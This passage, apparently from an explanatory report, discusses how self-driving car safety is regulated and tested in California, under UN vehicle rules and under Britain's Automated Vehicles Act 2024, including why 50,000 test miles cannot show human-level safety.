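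IIHS points out that the crash reports companies send to NHTSA after release don't have to include how far their cars have driven. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can count the other companies' crashes but can't calculate their crash rates.

To get a deployment permit in California under the rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) introduced in 2018, a manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, list conditions in which the car can't drive, summarise its testing, and certify that it is satisfied the car is safe. The manufacturer chooses the perception tests. A revision that the DMV proposed in 2025 adds a safety case and a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for light vehicles. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would only put an upper limit of 6,000 per 100 million miles on the crash rate, about 30 times the rate of reported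 human crashes in RAND's table. Testing over that distance can expose a car that is plainly unready, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

Many countries outside the United States use United Nations rules for vehicle type approval. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment on the Public Road?* (2023) tries to turn this requirement into a measurable risk. The requirement gives developers little guidance on novel inputs, because people can disagree about whether a truck covered in branches is reasonably foreseeable.

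In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving. It calls for a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after release. Authorities can choose test scenarios within the operational design domain, so an examiner could include an unusual object. The draft doesn't specify which objects to use or how many the car has to detect.

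In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. It has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act contains no perception tests. The principles and the authorisation rules will determine what evidence manufacturers must supply.
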